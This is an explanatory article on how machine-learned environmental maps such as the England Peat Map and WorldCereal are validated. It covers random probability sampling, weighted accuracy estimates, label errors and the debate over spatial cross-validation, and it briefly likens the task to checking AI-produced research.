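# Checking machine-learned environmental maps when field data are scarce, and what this suggests for overseeing AI-produced research

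## How machine-learned maps are made and why they are hard to check

A machine-learned environmental map gives a value for every place in an area, although people have measured only a few of those places. Scientists record a feature such as soil type or tree height at scattered points on the ground. They train a statistical model to predict that feature from data that cover the whole area, chiefly satellite images, and then run the model over the whole area. In the past decade, researchers have used this method to make global maps of canopy height, land cover, buildings, floods and soil worms, among other things.

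Checking such a map is in some ways harder than making it. A national map can have more than a billion cells, but field crews can visit perhaps tens of thousands. Scientists have to judge the rest from those few, and they disagree, sometimes sharply, about how to do it. People who oversee AI systems face a similar problem when the systems produce more research than experts can read, because they must also infer the quality of the whole from the small part they can check.

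### One map from start to finish

Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, published the England Peat Map in May 2025 and documented in detail how it was made. Kratz, Webb and colleagues (2025) report in *England Peat Map Project Final Report* that a survey on foot alone would have cost too much, and that England had too few surveyors to finish one in three years.

The work began in the field, where surveyors marked out 10-by-10-metre squares aligned with the pixels of the European Sentinel-2 satellites. In each square they took a soil core 40 cm deep and, where they found peaty soil, pushed a probe down at five spots and averaged the depths. Together with older surveys, this gave 103,404 records of whether peaty soil was present and 89,011 of its depth. Measurements like these are the map's reference data, which scientists treat as the truth.

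Next the team gathered and assessed 82 predictors, which are quantities known for every cell in the country. They included satellite reflectance in three seasons, radar, elevation from airborne laser scans, geology, and a land-use survey from the 1930s and 1940s that was one of the most useful.

A model then links predictors to measurements. Many mapmakers use a random forest, which is a set of decision trees. Each tree splits the field records by yes-or-no questions about the predictors (is this place above 300 metres?) until each group is fairly uniform. Its prediction for a new place is the average or most common value in the matching group. A random forest grows hundreds of trees on random resamples of the records and averages their predictions, which reduces the effect of any one tree's quirks. Natural England used a related method, XGBoost, which fits each new tree to the remaining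 errors of the earlier trees.

Finally, the team ran the model on every 10-metre cell in England, about 1.3 billion of them. The model gave each cell a probability of peaty soil, and the team counted cells at 40% or more as peaty, a total of 11,047 km². A second model predicted peat depth within this area. Its errors showed spatial autocorrelation, meaning that they tended to be similar at nearby points. So the team estimated the error between measured points by kriging, an interpolation method that gives nearer measurements more weight, and added the result to the predicted depth.

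### What the accuracy figures measure

Map accuracy means how closely the map agrees with the truth, averaged over every cell of the mapped area. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, treats it as a fixed property of the whole target area, which a set of test points can only estimate. For a quantity such as depth, the usual measure is the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

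Here ŷᵢ is the mapped value in cell i, yᵢ is the true value and N is the number of cells. Because the errors are squared, one error of two metres counts as much as four errors of one metre. For peat depth, surveyors know yᵢ in fewer than one cell in a thousand, so any published RMSE is calculated from the reference points alone.

R² is the share of variation in the measured values that the predictions account for. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the predictions are no better than giving every point the average. For the depth model, Kratz and colleagues report an RMSE of 67.5 cm and an R² of 0.47. These figures imply that using the average depth everywhere would have given an RMSE of a little over 90 cm, so the model removed only about a quarter of the typical error. The kriging correction improved the RMSE to 30.9 cm and the R² to 0.91. R² also depends on the choice of test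 points, because the same errors produce a higher R² where depths run from 10 cm to several metres than where they are all about the same.

For maps of classes, the percentage of cells classified correctly can be very misleading. One part of the peat project trained a model to find haggs, the steep-sided banks of peat that erosion leaves standing. The model classified 93% of test pixels correctly but found only 8% of the hagg pixels. Because haggs are rare, a model can miss almost all of them and still classify nearly every pixel correctly. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 (best), accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and for haggs it was 0.05. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, giving rare classes the same weight as common ones. For peatland vegetation, the project reports an overall F1 of 0.93, but the macro-F1 over the eight classes works out at 0.79. Heather-dominated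 bog, which covers much of the uplands, scored 0.97, while bog moss scored 0.66.

### Testing on held-back points

Most mapmakers get their figures by holding back part of the data. In random cross-validation they deal the reference points at random into, say, ten groups, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every group has served once as the test. Natural England's published peat extent and depth scores come from a single round of the same idea, in which a random quarter of the records tested a model trained on the other three quarters. (While developing the models the team also used spatial cross-validation, which keeps test points geographically apart from training points.)

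Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, explain when random splitting works. If the reference points are a simple random sample of the mapped area, the held-back points resemble the cells the model has to predict. If the points are clustered, a typical test point has a training point close by, and autocorrelation makes it easy to predict. A typical map cell has no such neighbour, so the score comes out too good. The peat depth scores may be too good for the same reason. Kriging more than halved the RMSE at the test points, but it relies on nearby measurements, and its correction fades with distance from them. For a moor with no depth measurements, the uncorrected model's RMSE of 67.5 cm is probably a better guide to the error, although it also comes from clustered points.

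Locations can be compared by their conditions as well as by their distance on the ground. In predictor space, each predictor is an axis, and places with similar conditions lie close together. Two bogs at opposite ends of England may nearly coincide in this space, while a limestone crag and the bog just below it lie far apart. Extrapolation means predicting for places or conditions unlike those in the training data. When a tree-based model extrapolates, it still returns a number from whichever group the cell falls into, and it does not flag that number as a guess.

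Meyer and Pebesma consider such predictions typically meaningless and want mapmakers to grey them out. Hengl, van den Hoogen and Routh (2022) disagree. In *Ways forward for Machine Learning to make useful global environmental datasets*, they argue that extrapolation is often useful, as in climate scenarios, and that an error estimate for a doubtful cell is more useful than a blank. They would keep doubtful cells on the map, but ask mapmakers to publish a layer showing how far each cell departs from the training data.

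### Why field data are scarce and clustered

A random sample of the whole area would remove much of this problem, but few projects can afford one. The peat project paid for new fieldwork to fill gaps in older data. Its contractors completed 342 of the 935 soil surveys first planned, then 68 of 164 in a second round, because equipment arrived late, trained soil surveyors were hard to find, and landowners could refuse access. The team wanted to place sites at random within each region where it could, but refusals left what Kratz and colleagues call "a degree of selection bias".

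About 87% of the presence and absence records came from other people's surveys. Many of those people wanted to plan or monitor the restoration of a particular bog, so their points are concentrated at restoration sites. One of the project's regions had 49,635 records of peaty soil, while another, where the team noted a significant shortage of data, had 660. The team could not use some existing measurements because part of a lowland survey from the 1980s survives only on paper, and other datasets arrived too late or without a clear licence.

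Global databases show the same pattern on a larger scale. None of the global studies that Meyer and Pebesma discuss used a probability sample, one drawn at random with known chances of selection. Most merged whatever data they could find, and the data points are concentrated in Europe and North America, and within them in heavily researched areas. Rolf notes that countries differ widely in how often they collect representative data on farming and population. Hengl and colleagues also point to the high cost of new observations, mismatched measurement standards and legal limits on sharing data. Field crews presumably also collect less data where roads are poor or travel is unsafe.

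### Four activities that pass for validation

Mapmakers often present quite different exercises as evidence that a map is right. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, July 2026), a guide to making large maps from satellite data, separates four: model evaluation, the model's own uncertainty, map comparison and map validation. According to the guide, only map validation measures the quality of the finished map.

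The peat map's figures come from model evaluation, which scores a model on held-back data. The scores for peat extent look excellent, with 95.4% of test points correct and an F1 of 0.913. But the model marked 4.9% of the test points without peaty soil as peaty. If that rate held across all the land in England without peaty soil, it would create nearly 6,000 km² of false peat, more than half of the area mapped as peaty. The real figure is probably much lower, since a good deal of England is chalk, clay or town, where peat is easy to rule out. The test cannot show how much lower, because its points do not represent the country. Sialelli and colleagues add that training and test data from the same source tend to share errors, which inflates the score.

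Many models also produce a measure of uncertainty, such as a probability for each class. WorldCereal, a global cropland map, includes such a confidence layer, but its makers state that the layer "does not reflect actual accuracy". A model trained on skewed data can assign a high probability to the wrong class.

Map comparison shows how two maps differ, but the difference alone does not show which map is closer to the truth. For example, the older map of England's peaty soils showed 12,071 km², about a thousand more than the new one. Comparison is easily mistaken for validation. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) treats the Cropland Data Layer, a US government crop map, as ground truth for a random forest, and finds the errors mostly along field edges and in narrow or fragmented fields. The government map was itself made by classifying satellite images, so the random forest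 may be right at some of those edges. The paper also includes an independent validation by people.

Map validation compares a finished map with independent reference data of higher quality. For WorldCereal's cropland layer, the team drew 50,000 sites at random before producing the maps, and several experts labelled each site from detailed satellite images. Sialelli and colleagues contrast this with a recent global map of canopy height. Its makers tested it on held-back readings from GEDI, an orbiting laser instrument that takes no measurements north of 51.6° latitude, so they did not test the map's forests beyond that line. The difference is due more to what is being mapped than to how careful the teams were, and the maps that most need fieldwork for validation are the least likely to get it. An expert can recognise cropland in a satellite image but cannot read the height of a tree from one,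 and someone has to visit a site with a probe to check for peat under heather.

### Who uses the maps and what an error can cost

Countries that claim credit for protecting forests under REDD+, a United Nations climate scheme, base their claims on mapped estimates of forest extent and change. Aid organisations use maps to find damaged areas and people at risk, and Rolf lists conservation, food security, public health and estimating wealth among the other uses. Researchers also use maps to make other maps. Meyer and Pebesma describe global soil maps that were made from modelled climate maps and were then used to map soil nematodes and the potential for restoring forests. At each step, the researchers treated the modelled values as if they were true.

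The peat map shows how a model's error can end up in a finished map. *Flawed peat map risks land use and funding mistakes*, in Farmers Weekly, reports that Cat Frampton, a farmer on Dartmoor in south-west England, found rock, water and even shadows on her land marked as peat. Her complaint about shadows matches a weakness that Kratz and colleagues acknowledge. Their model, which detects bare peat in aerial photographs, finds too much of it in shaded areas, although its overall accuracy was 97%. Frampton blames too little testing in places without peat. The national totals do not obviously support her, since records of peat's absence outnumber records of its presence by about three to one, but the ratio is reversed in some areas, and she may be right there.

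Natural England advised against using the map for single sites. Its *A new peat map for England* (2025) states that it did not design the map for the government's consultation on burning moorland either, though it suggests that respondents might find the map of interest. The Forestry Commission has nevertheless built the data into its tools, and the government's Land Use Framework refers to the data, in both cases without a clear warning. Farmers Weekly warns that farmers may waste time on unsuitable schemes or face penalties, and that restoration money may go to land without peat, but it gives no measured losses. The National Farmers' Union calls for a properly funded mapping process in *Accurate baseline data 'essential' for new peatland map*. Natural England's chairman, Tony Juniper, maintains that the map will lead to better decisions. The previous map was not a safe alternative either,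 since it relied largely on fieldwork from the 1980s and came with no information about its accuracy. Frampton is worried because she finds the errors harder to contest each time another organisation builds the published map into its own system.

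## Random field samples and what they guarantee

A random sample of field visits can settle disputes like Frampton's complaint about false peat. Surveyors would pick squares at random from the land that Natural England mapped as peaty, probe each one, and calculate the share without peat. That share would estimate the error rate over all 11,047 km², without any assumptions about how peat forms or how the model works.

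Statisticians call this approach design-based inference, because its validity rests on the random selection of the sample, not on a model of the landscape. The ground and the finished map are both fixed, so the only random element is the choice of places to check. In *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (2025), Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues recommend it for land cover maps in general. They wrote for the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), which space agencies use to coordinate their work, and call a map without an accuracy assessment "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis". An earlier and widely used guide, Olofsson, Foody and colleagues' *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (2013), divides the work into choosing the places, recording the truth at each one, and calculating the result.

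### Choosing the places

The places have to form a probability sample. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues explain in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) that every cell of the map must have some chance of selection, and the team must know this chance for the cells it selects. This chance, called the inclusion probability, is 1 in 2,000 if a team draws 500 cells out of a million and all are equally likely to be drawn. Points chosen for being near a road don't qualify, because cells far from any road had no chance of selection. Merged databases of old surveys don't qualify either, because nobody can work out how likely past surveyors were to visit a given place.

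Locations need not all have the same chance of being selected. Teams often divide the area into strata, commonly the classes of the map they want to check, and draw a separate random sample from each so that small classes get enough points. They can also put extra points where they expect the map to be worst, provided they keep track of each location's chance of selection. To save travel, some teams draw whole blocks of neighbouring cells. One team used blocks 27 km across so that an aircraft could cover each in a day. But neighbouring cells tend to be similar. In a study of European land cover that Olofsson and colleagues cite, a block 10 km across gave no more information than 25 separate random points.

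The number of points depends on the precision a team wants and hardly at all on the size of the area. For a simple random sample it is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected accuracy, d is the acceptable margin and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. (If a team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.) To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within 2 percentage points, a team needs 864 points. They would do for one county or for all 1.3 billion cells of the peat map.

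### Recording the truth at each place

At each selected place, someone has to decide what is there, following rules the team wrote beforehand. The rules specify the unit, normally one map cell, and a source of evidence better than the map, such as a field visit, sharper images, or a slower and more careful reading of the images used to make the map. They also cover mixed cells. If forest means at least 70% tree cover, an interpreter can lay a grid of dots over the cell and count those that fall on trees, but a cell close to the threshold needs many dots to classify.

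The image dates also have to match the period the map covers. For a map of clearing between July 2000 and July 2010, an image from the following autumn may show felling that happened too late to count. Differing definitions of forest also cause problems. When foresters fell a plantation and replant it, the land loses its tree cover but is still forest by land use. An interpreter can see in an image that the trees have gone, but not whether the owner intends to replant.

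### Weighting the points: a worked example

Suppose a map of a 100,000 km² region shows 2,000 km² of recently cleared forest. A team draws 200 random points from the mapped clearing and 800 from the other 98,000 km². Interpreters find clearing at 170 of the 200 points and at 8 of the 800.

To turn these counts into areas, the team weights each point by one divided by its inclusion probability. If the cells are 10 metres wide, the mapped clearing contains 20 million of them, so each had a chance of 1 in 100,000, and each selected cell stands for 100,000 cells, or 10 km². In the rest of the region the chance was 1 in 1,225,000, and each selected cell stands for 122.5 km². The estimated cleared area is therefore

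170 × 10 + 8 × 122.5 = 1,700 + 980 = 2,680 km²

The same weights turn the other counts into areas:

| Area in km² | Cleared on the ground | Not cleared on the ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped as cleared | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Mapped as not cleared | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,680 | 97,320 | 100,000 |

The map and the ground agree on 1,700 + 97,020 km², so the overall accuracy is 98.7%. This is only slightly above the 97.3% that a map showing no clearing would score. Of the 2,000 km² that the map marks as cleared, 1,700 km² really is, which gives a user's accuracy of 85%. Of the 2,680 km² that is really cleared, the map shows 1,700 km², which gives a producer's accuracy of only 63%.

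Without the weights, the results would be badly wrong. Of the 1,000 points, 178 are cleared, so an unweighted count would suggest 17,800 km² of clearing, and the map would seem to show 96% of it (170 of the 178 points).

For the margin, Olofsson and colleagues give the standard error of the cleared share:

SE = √[ Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / (nₕ − 1) ]

Here Wₕ is the share of the region in stratum h, pₕ is the share of that stratum's points that are cleared, and nₕ is the number of points. With the numbers above,

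SE = √[ 0.02² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 199 + 0.98² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 799 ] ≈ 0.0035

Multiplying this by 100,000 km² gives about 349 km², and 1.96 times that is a 95% margin of about 680 km². The true area is probably between 2,000 and 3,360 km², so the mapped figure of 2,000 km² is only just compatible with the sample. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 8 cleared points outside the mapped clearing, each of which adds 122.5 km² to the estimate. The 63% figure is rough for the same reason, with a margin of about 16 percentage points either way.

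The team could have estimated the cleared area without a map by scattering 1,000 points over the region. The margin of error would have been about 1,000 km², and reducing it to 680 km² would have taken about 2,150 points. So even a map that misses more than a third of the clearing can halve the number of points the team has to check, if the team uses the map to decide where to place them.

### Why similar neighbours do not bias the result

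A random sample needs no correction for the spatial autocorrelation that inflates scores from clustered test points. Write eᵢ for the map's error in cell i and πᵢ for the cell's inclusion probability. The estimate of the mean squared error is

(1/N) × Σ eᵢ² / πᵢ

where N is the number of cells in the map and the sum runs over the sampled cells only. Now imagine drawing the sample again and again. Cell i turns up in a fraction πᵢ of the samples and adds eᵢ²/πᵢ each time, so on average it adds exactly eᵢ². Summed over all N cells and divided by N, this is the true mean squared error. Nothing in the calculation refers to where a cell is or what its neighbours are like.

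A map of four cells in a row shows the same thing. Suppose the map is right in two cells and wrong in two, and the wrong cells either fill one half of the row or alternate with the right ones. A team that checks two cells at random can draw six different pairs. In either arrangement, one pair is all right, one is all wrong and four are mixed, so the average result and its spread are the same. If the team instead picks the left or right half at random and checks both cells in it, the average is still correct, but when the wrong cells fill one half, the team finds either no errors or only errors. Autocorrelation therefore makes block samples less precise, though it does not bias them.

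A randomly chosen test point may therefore lie right next to a training point. Some of the map's cells also lie next to training points, and a random sample includes them in proportion. Wadoux and colleagues use this argument against earlier papers which held that autocorrelation invalidates the usual ways of checking maps, and random samples gave unbiased results in their simulation. Attempts to avoid autocorrelation can do harm. Tyukavina and colleagues point out that if a team refuses to test near its training plots, its result holds only for the land outside the excluded zones. If the team discards random points for being too close together, it changes the inclusion probabilities in ways that may be impossible to calculate.

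### From cropland to crop types

WorldCereal, a well-funded project, was able to validate its maps at 50,000 random sites. At each site, experts examined a square of five by five satellite pixels. They could consult detailed images from several dates, street-level photographs and graphs of how green the site was over the year. The validation covers temporary crops, which grow for less than a year, though the validation report, IIASA's *WorldCereal phase 1* (2024), also counts sugar cane, asparagus and cassava.

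The team estimated a global user's accuracy of 88.5% and a producer's accuracy of 92.1%, both to within about half a percentage point. Together these imply that the map shows about 4% more cropland than there is. Accuracy was lower in Asia and lowest in Africa, where fields are harder to map and training data are scarce.

Crop type was harder to check than cropland, because an expert can usually see from above that someone has ploughed and harvested a field but often cannot tell what grew there. *Global Seasonal Crop Mapping*, a summary from the Belgian science policy office (BELSPO), therefore distinguishes the "formal statistical validation" of cropland from a mere verification of crop types against whatever field data were available. Some of the evidence came from street-level photographs. *Global Crop Type Validation Data Set for ESA WorldCereal System* (Lesiv, Bilous and colleagues,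 2023) describes how people searched through many of these photographs for the few that clearly showed a crop mature enough to identify.

A field could enter that dataset only if a camera had passed it at the right time of year, so most of the world's fields had no chance of being included. The map matched the photographs in 82.5% of cases, which the team deliberately called "overall agreement" rather than accuracy. That wording was right, because nobody can say whether fields out of sight of the road would give a higher or lower figure.

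Land cover is easier to identify from above, and its validation samples have become very large. For WorldCover, the European Space Agency's global map with 10-metre cells, CEOS describes a validation set of more than 21,000 sampling units, with at least 3,000 on each continent. Each unit contains a hundred cells, for a total of over two million, but the precision of the accuracy estimate depends mainly on the number of units because cells in the same unit resemble each other. The designers did not base the sampling strata on any existing land cover map. WorldCover's estimated overall accuracy was about 75% for 2020 and 77% for 2021.

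Such figures are averages, and a small country may contain only a few of the sampled units. Tyukavina and colleagues advise anyone who wants to use a global map in one region to draw a new sample there. Similarly, Frampton would learn little about her own fields from a national sample of peat.

### Cost, rare classes and places out of reach

Tyukavina and colleagues want mapmakers to set aside at least 30% of a project's budget for checking the map. Checking a soil map requires a visit to every sampled point. Gerard Heuvelink, one of Wadoux's co-authors, regards random sampling as the gold standard for soil maps but accepts that the cost can rule it out, according to a report of his lecture by ISRIC (2021), a soil research institute in the Netherlands.

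The fieldwork needed for a single national accuracy figure is more manageable than it may sound. The contractors on the peat project completed 410 soil surveys in two rounds of fieldwork. By the formula above, 410 random points across England would have been enough to measure an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 percentage points. But peaty soil covers only about a twelfth of England in the new map, so about 35 of the points would have fallen on it, and the margin of error for the mapped peat alone would have been around 10 percentage points. Random points spread across a whole country also take longer to reach than sites the surveyors can group together.

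Rare classes need many sample points for the same reason. To estimate the area of a class that covers half a region with a standard error of a tenth of that area, a team needs 100 simple random points. For a class that covers 3%, it needs 3,233. Stratifying the sample helps a good deal, and Olofsson and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 points in each rare class. This measures false alarms well, but missed cases are harder to estimate because they are scattered through the large remainder, as in the clearing example.

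Maps tend to miss change along the edges of the patches they show, so one remedy is to sample a narrow band around those patches as a separate stratum. An example from Nepal in Tyukavina and colleagues' guide starts with 100 trial points in each of six strata. Forest loss was found at 85 points in the mapped loss, at 5 in a band one pixel wide around mapped losses and gains, and at none in the core of the stable forest. Weighting the results from all six strata by area gives an estimate that about 3% of the country had lost forest, nearly twice the share on the map. Finding no loss in the core sample does not rule out loss there, because if 3% of the core forest had been lost, 100 random points would still have missed all of it about one time in twenty.

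Surveyors cannot check some places at all, because of danger, persistent cloud or a landowner's refusal. These places have an inclusion probability of, in effect, zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Suppose surveyors reach 80% of their points and find the map right at 90% of those. If they know nothing about the rest, the accuracy of the whole map could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. Olofsson and colleagues ask teams to report how many points they lost, and accept that teams must otherwise rely on judgement to decide how well the remaining points represent the area. If places are only remote, a team can make them a separate stratum, visit a few at random and give each a large weight. The estimate stays unbiased, but its margin of error is wider.

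### When the reference labels are wrong

Real interpreters make mistakes, though the discussion so far has assumed they are always right. Tyukavina and colleagues cite one study in which experts looking at the same images disagreed on about 30% of cases, and another in which disagreement reached about 40%. In a third, interpreters agreed 88% of the time overall and 94% on water, but only 46% on recently disturbed land.

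Even a low rate of interpreter error can ruin the estimate for a rare class. In the clearing example, interpreters found 8 cleared points among the 800 outside the mapped clearing. If they mistook one uncleared point in a hundred for a cleared one, they would report about 8 even if the map had missed nothing. The entire estimate of 980 km² of missed clearing could therefore come from their mistakes. A bigger sample would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

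Label errors make a map look worse if they are unrelated to the map's own errors, and better if the map shares them. In one calculation with unrelated errors, a map correctly shows 90% of a class that covers a fifth of the area, but it appears to show only 76% when checked against labels that are 95% accurate. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a simulation by Radoux and Bogaert of maps with accuracies between 80% and 93%. For each map, Radoux and Bogaert made a set of reference labels in which half of the errors were also errors in that map. When they judged all the maps by one map's set, that map scored highest, even when others were up to 13 percentage points more accurate.

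Blind labelling is the main protection against this. Interpreters label each point without seeing what the map shows there, because someone who knows the map shows a clearing is more likely to see one in a blurred image. Ideally, they also work for a different organisation and had no part in making the map. Labels held back from the training data lack this independence, even if they come from a random sample.

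Labelling each point several times deals with slips and differences of judgement. In many land cover teams, interpreters now label every point independently, then discuss any disagreements until they settle on a label. Taking a majority vote is simpler, but its bias grows when interpreters tend to make the same mistakes. A team that cannot afford to label the whole sample more than once can relabel a random part of it and use the disagreement to widen the margin of error.

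Tyukavina and colleagues advise against dropping sample points that are hard to label. CEOS lists an accuracy of 70.77% for another European Space Agency series of global land cover maps, but the figure is based on only 1,344 of the 2,700 points in the database. Interpreters labelled these points with high confidence, and a single class covers at least 90% of the unit at each one. Maps are probably less accurate in mixed and ambiguous places, so the figure is likely to be too high for the land as a whole.

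Interpreters who agree can still all be wrong, for instance if they all mistake the same shadow for a clearing. Olofsson and colleagues note that repeated labelling shows how much interpreters vary, but that measuring how far they are from the truth requires comparison with a better source, such as a field visit. Label accuracy can matter more than the number of labels. In another of Radoux and Bogaert's comparisons, 100 sites with 99% accurate labels gave a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 sites with 95% accurate labels.

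## Reanalyses and simulations of spatial cross-validation

Most mapmakers have no random sample of the area they are mapping, so they test a map on the same clustered data they used to train it, usually by random cross-validation. For about twenty years, some ecologists and geographers have argued that this makes maps look much more accurate than they are, and that test points should lie well away from training points. Critics reply that separating the points makes maps look much less accurate than they are. Both sides have good evidence, and they disagree mostly because they were trying to estimate different errors.

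### Blocks and buffers

Block cross-validation works like random cross-validation, except that the mapmaker lays a grid over the study area and holds back all the reference points in one square at a time. The points held back can also come from several scattered squares or form a natural cluster. For example, *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) compares models of norovirus concentrations at 152 sewage treatment works, using a grid to sort the sites into ten groups. The squares are about as wide as the autocorrelation range, the distance beyond which two places are no more alike than any other pair.

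Test points near the edge of a block still have training points just across the line. Some mapmakers therefore add a buffer, a zone around the test points from which they remove all training data. In buffered leave-one-out cross-validation, they hold out one point at a time, remove every training point within a chosen radius of it, train a model on the rest and predict the value at the held-out point. This gives close control over the distance between test and training data, but it requires a new model for every test point.

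### The argument for keeping test points apart

Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) explain the reasoning at length in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*. They imagine a lizard that spread through an archipelago from one island, so that neighbouring islands have similar numbers of lizards. Neighbouring islands also have similar climates, so a model can use climate as a rough proxy for location and predict lizard numbers similar to those on nearby islands, even if climate has no effect on lizards. The model will predict well for any island close to those in its training data but may fail completely in another archipelago.

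A little arithmetic shows how far copying can go. Suppose a model ignores its predictors and gives each place the value of the nearest training point. Let σ² be the variance of the mapped quantity and ρ the correlation between two places that far apart. The mean squared error is then 2σ²(1 − ρ), and so

R² = 1 − 2(1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1

If ρ is 0.9, copying gives an R² of 0.8, which would look impressive in a paper. If ρ is 0.5, the R² is zero, and at greater distances, where ρ is lower still, copying is worse than using the overall average. When clustered data are split at random, most test points are close enough to a training point for ρ to be high.

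Roberts and colleagues conclude that test data should be independent of training data, and recommend block cross-validation wherever nearby observations resemble each other. They tested this on 100 artificial landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells, in which the abundance of a species depended in complicated ways on four environmental variables. They measured the true error by training a model on one landscape and using it to predict the other 99. Random splitting greatly underestimated this error, while blocks and buffers gave much closer estimates.

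They also found that the type of test affects which model a researcher picks. In another simulation, the body masses of 50 imaginary species depended on latitude, and closely related species deviated from the pattern in similar ways. Random cross-validation picked the correct form of equation in fewer than one run in five, and more often picked one that was too complicated. Holding back whole branches of the family tree for testing led to much better choices.

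### Reanalyses of biomass, nematodes and leaves

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, applied the argument to tropical forest biomass (the weight of the trees above ground). They started from two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon. Both had good validation scores, but they showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, so at least one had to be badly wrong there.

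Their reference data came from logging companies' inventories of 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots across five countries. The team averaged the plots within 1 km cells and kept the 28,225 cells that had enough plots and stable forest cover. They trained a random forest on 9 satellite variables and 27 describing climate, terrain and soil. Because biomass was autocorrelated up to about 120 km, they grouped the cells into 44 clusters up to 150 km across for the spatial test.

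| Test | R² | RMSE (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation, 10 groups | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial cross-validation, 44 clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Average of the training data, no predictors | – | 82 |

In the random test, the model's error was 31% lower than the error from predicting the average everywhere. In the spatial test, it was only about 5% lower. (The team calculated R² as a squared correlation, which ignores any constant bias, but the RMSE supports the same conclusion.) The team then ran buffered leave-one-out tests on 1,000 cells, widening the buffer in steps of 10 km. R² was about 0.50 with no buffer, 0.15 at 50 km, and almost zero beyond 100 km.

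To find out what the model was using, Ploton and colleagues trained a second one on latitude and longitude alone. It did about as well as the model with 36 predictors at every buffer distance. They also predicted each cell's coordinates from its climate, terrain and reflectance, with an error of only about 25 km, so the predictors reveal roughly where a cell is. A standard check for spatial patterns in the model's remaining errors showed no problem after random cross-validation.

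Coordinates alone do as well, but the other predictors could still be useful. If biomass followed rainfall, and rainfall changed smoothly across the region, coordinates would stand in for rainfall wherever there were training points nearby. The results with wide buffers are stronger evidence against the other predictors. At 100 km from the nearest training cell, a model that had learned a real effect of rainfall should predict better than coordinates alone, and this one did not.

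Ploton and colleagues made a similar comparison for a global map of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms. The mapmakers had reported an R² of 0.86 from random cross-validation, and a model using only coordinates reached 0.80. By itself, this comparison is open to the rainfall objection because the test points were not spatially separated from the training points.

Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2023) ran the missing test in *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models*. They reproduced published global maps of nematodes, potential tree cover and specific leaf area (a leaf's area divided by its dry weight), as described in their earlier conference abstract, *Global maps from local data* (2022). *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) gives the scores for two of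 these maps. With spatial instead of random cross-validation, R² fell from 0.46 to 0.19 for nematodes and from 0.62 to 0.30 for specific leaf area. Something besides the type of split also affects the scores, because the published nematode score was 0.86 and the reproduced one 0.46, both with random cross-validation.

Ludwig and colleagues also used spatial tests to choose predictors. Dropping those that did not help with predictions far from the field data made the models more transferable without making them worse in densely sampled areas. The models still could not produce reliable global maps without gaps.

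### Why a lower score may be no closer to the truth

These reanalyses show that the score depends heavily on how far the test points are from the training points. They cannot show which score is closer to the map's accuracy, because all of the test points come from the original data and nobody knows the biomass of the forest between the logging concessions. A researcher can lower almost any score by making the test harder, but that does not necessarily make the score more accurate.

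There is not always a natural distance at which to stop widening the buffer, either. Roberts and colleagues modelled where Douglas firs grow in western North America and found that the model's errors were no longer autocorrelated beyond about 220 km. But its accuracy continued to fall as they widened the buffer to 1,500 km. They suspect this is because competition, disease and the trees' local adaptations differ between distant regions. Mapmakers who chose buffers of 250 km and 1,000 km would report quite different scores for the same map.

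Ploton and colleagues claim only that the published carbon maps would be no better than interpolating between the training measurements, not that the maps are wrong. They could not test those maps because the mapmakers had not released the locations of their data. They also accept that other ways of using the satellite images might work better. But they call random cross-validation "inherently invalid" for spatial data, which is a much broader claim.

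### The Amazon simulation

To find out which test comes closest to the right answer, researchers need to know that answer. Wadoux and colleagues therefore treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth. This gave them about 1.5 million 1 km cells with known values.

In each run they picked 500 cells and trained a random forest on those cells' biomass and 28 predictors. They mapped the whole rectangle with the model and compared every cell with the truth to get the map's actual RMSE. They then estimated this RMSE from the 500 training cells alone, using random cross-validation, spatial cross-validation with clusters, and buffered leave-one-out. For the two spatial methods they reused Ploton and colleagues' code and their rule that the separation should be slightly longer than the autocorrelation range, which gave a separation of 350 km here.

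They did this 500 times for each of three sampling designs. In the first, they spaced the training cells evenly from a random starting point, in the second they drew cells completely at random, and in the third they drew areas at random and then cells within them, which produced clusters.

Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the evenly spread and the fully random cells, but too optimistic for the clustered cells. Both forms of spatial cross-validation were too pessimistic under all three designs, the buffered form severely so. Even for the clustered cells, random cross-validation was closer to the true error than spatial cross-validation.

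The distances explain much of this. If 500 points lie at random in a rectangle of that size, the average cell is about 28 km from the nearest one. In the buffered test, the nearest training point was at least 350 km away, more than twelve times as far. A circle with a 350 km radius covers a quarter of the rectangle, so for a test point near the middle, the model lost about a quarter of its training data. It also lost most of the points with similar conditions, and often had to extrapolate. The finished map required far less extrapolation because the model had all 500 points.

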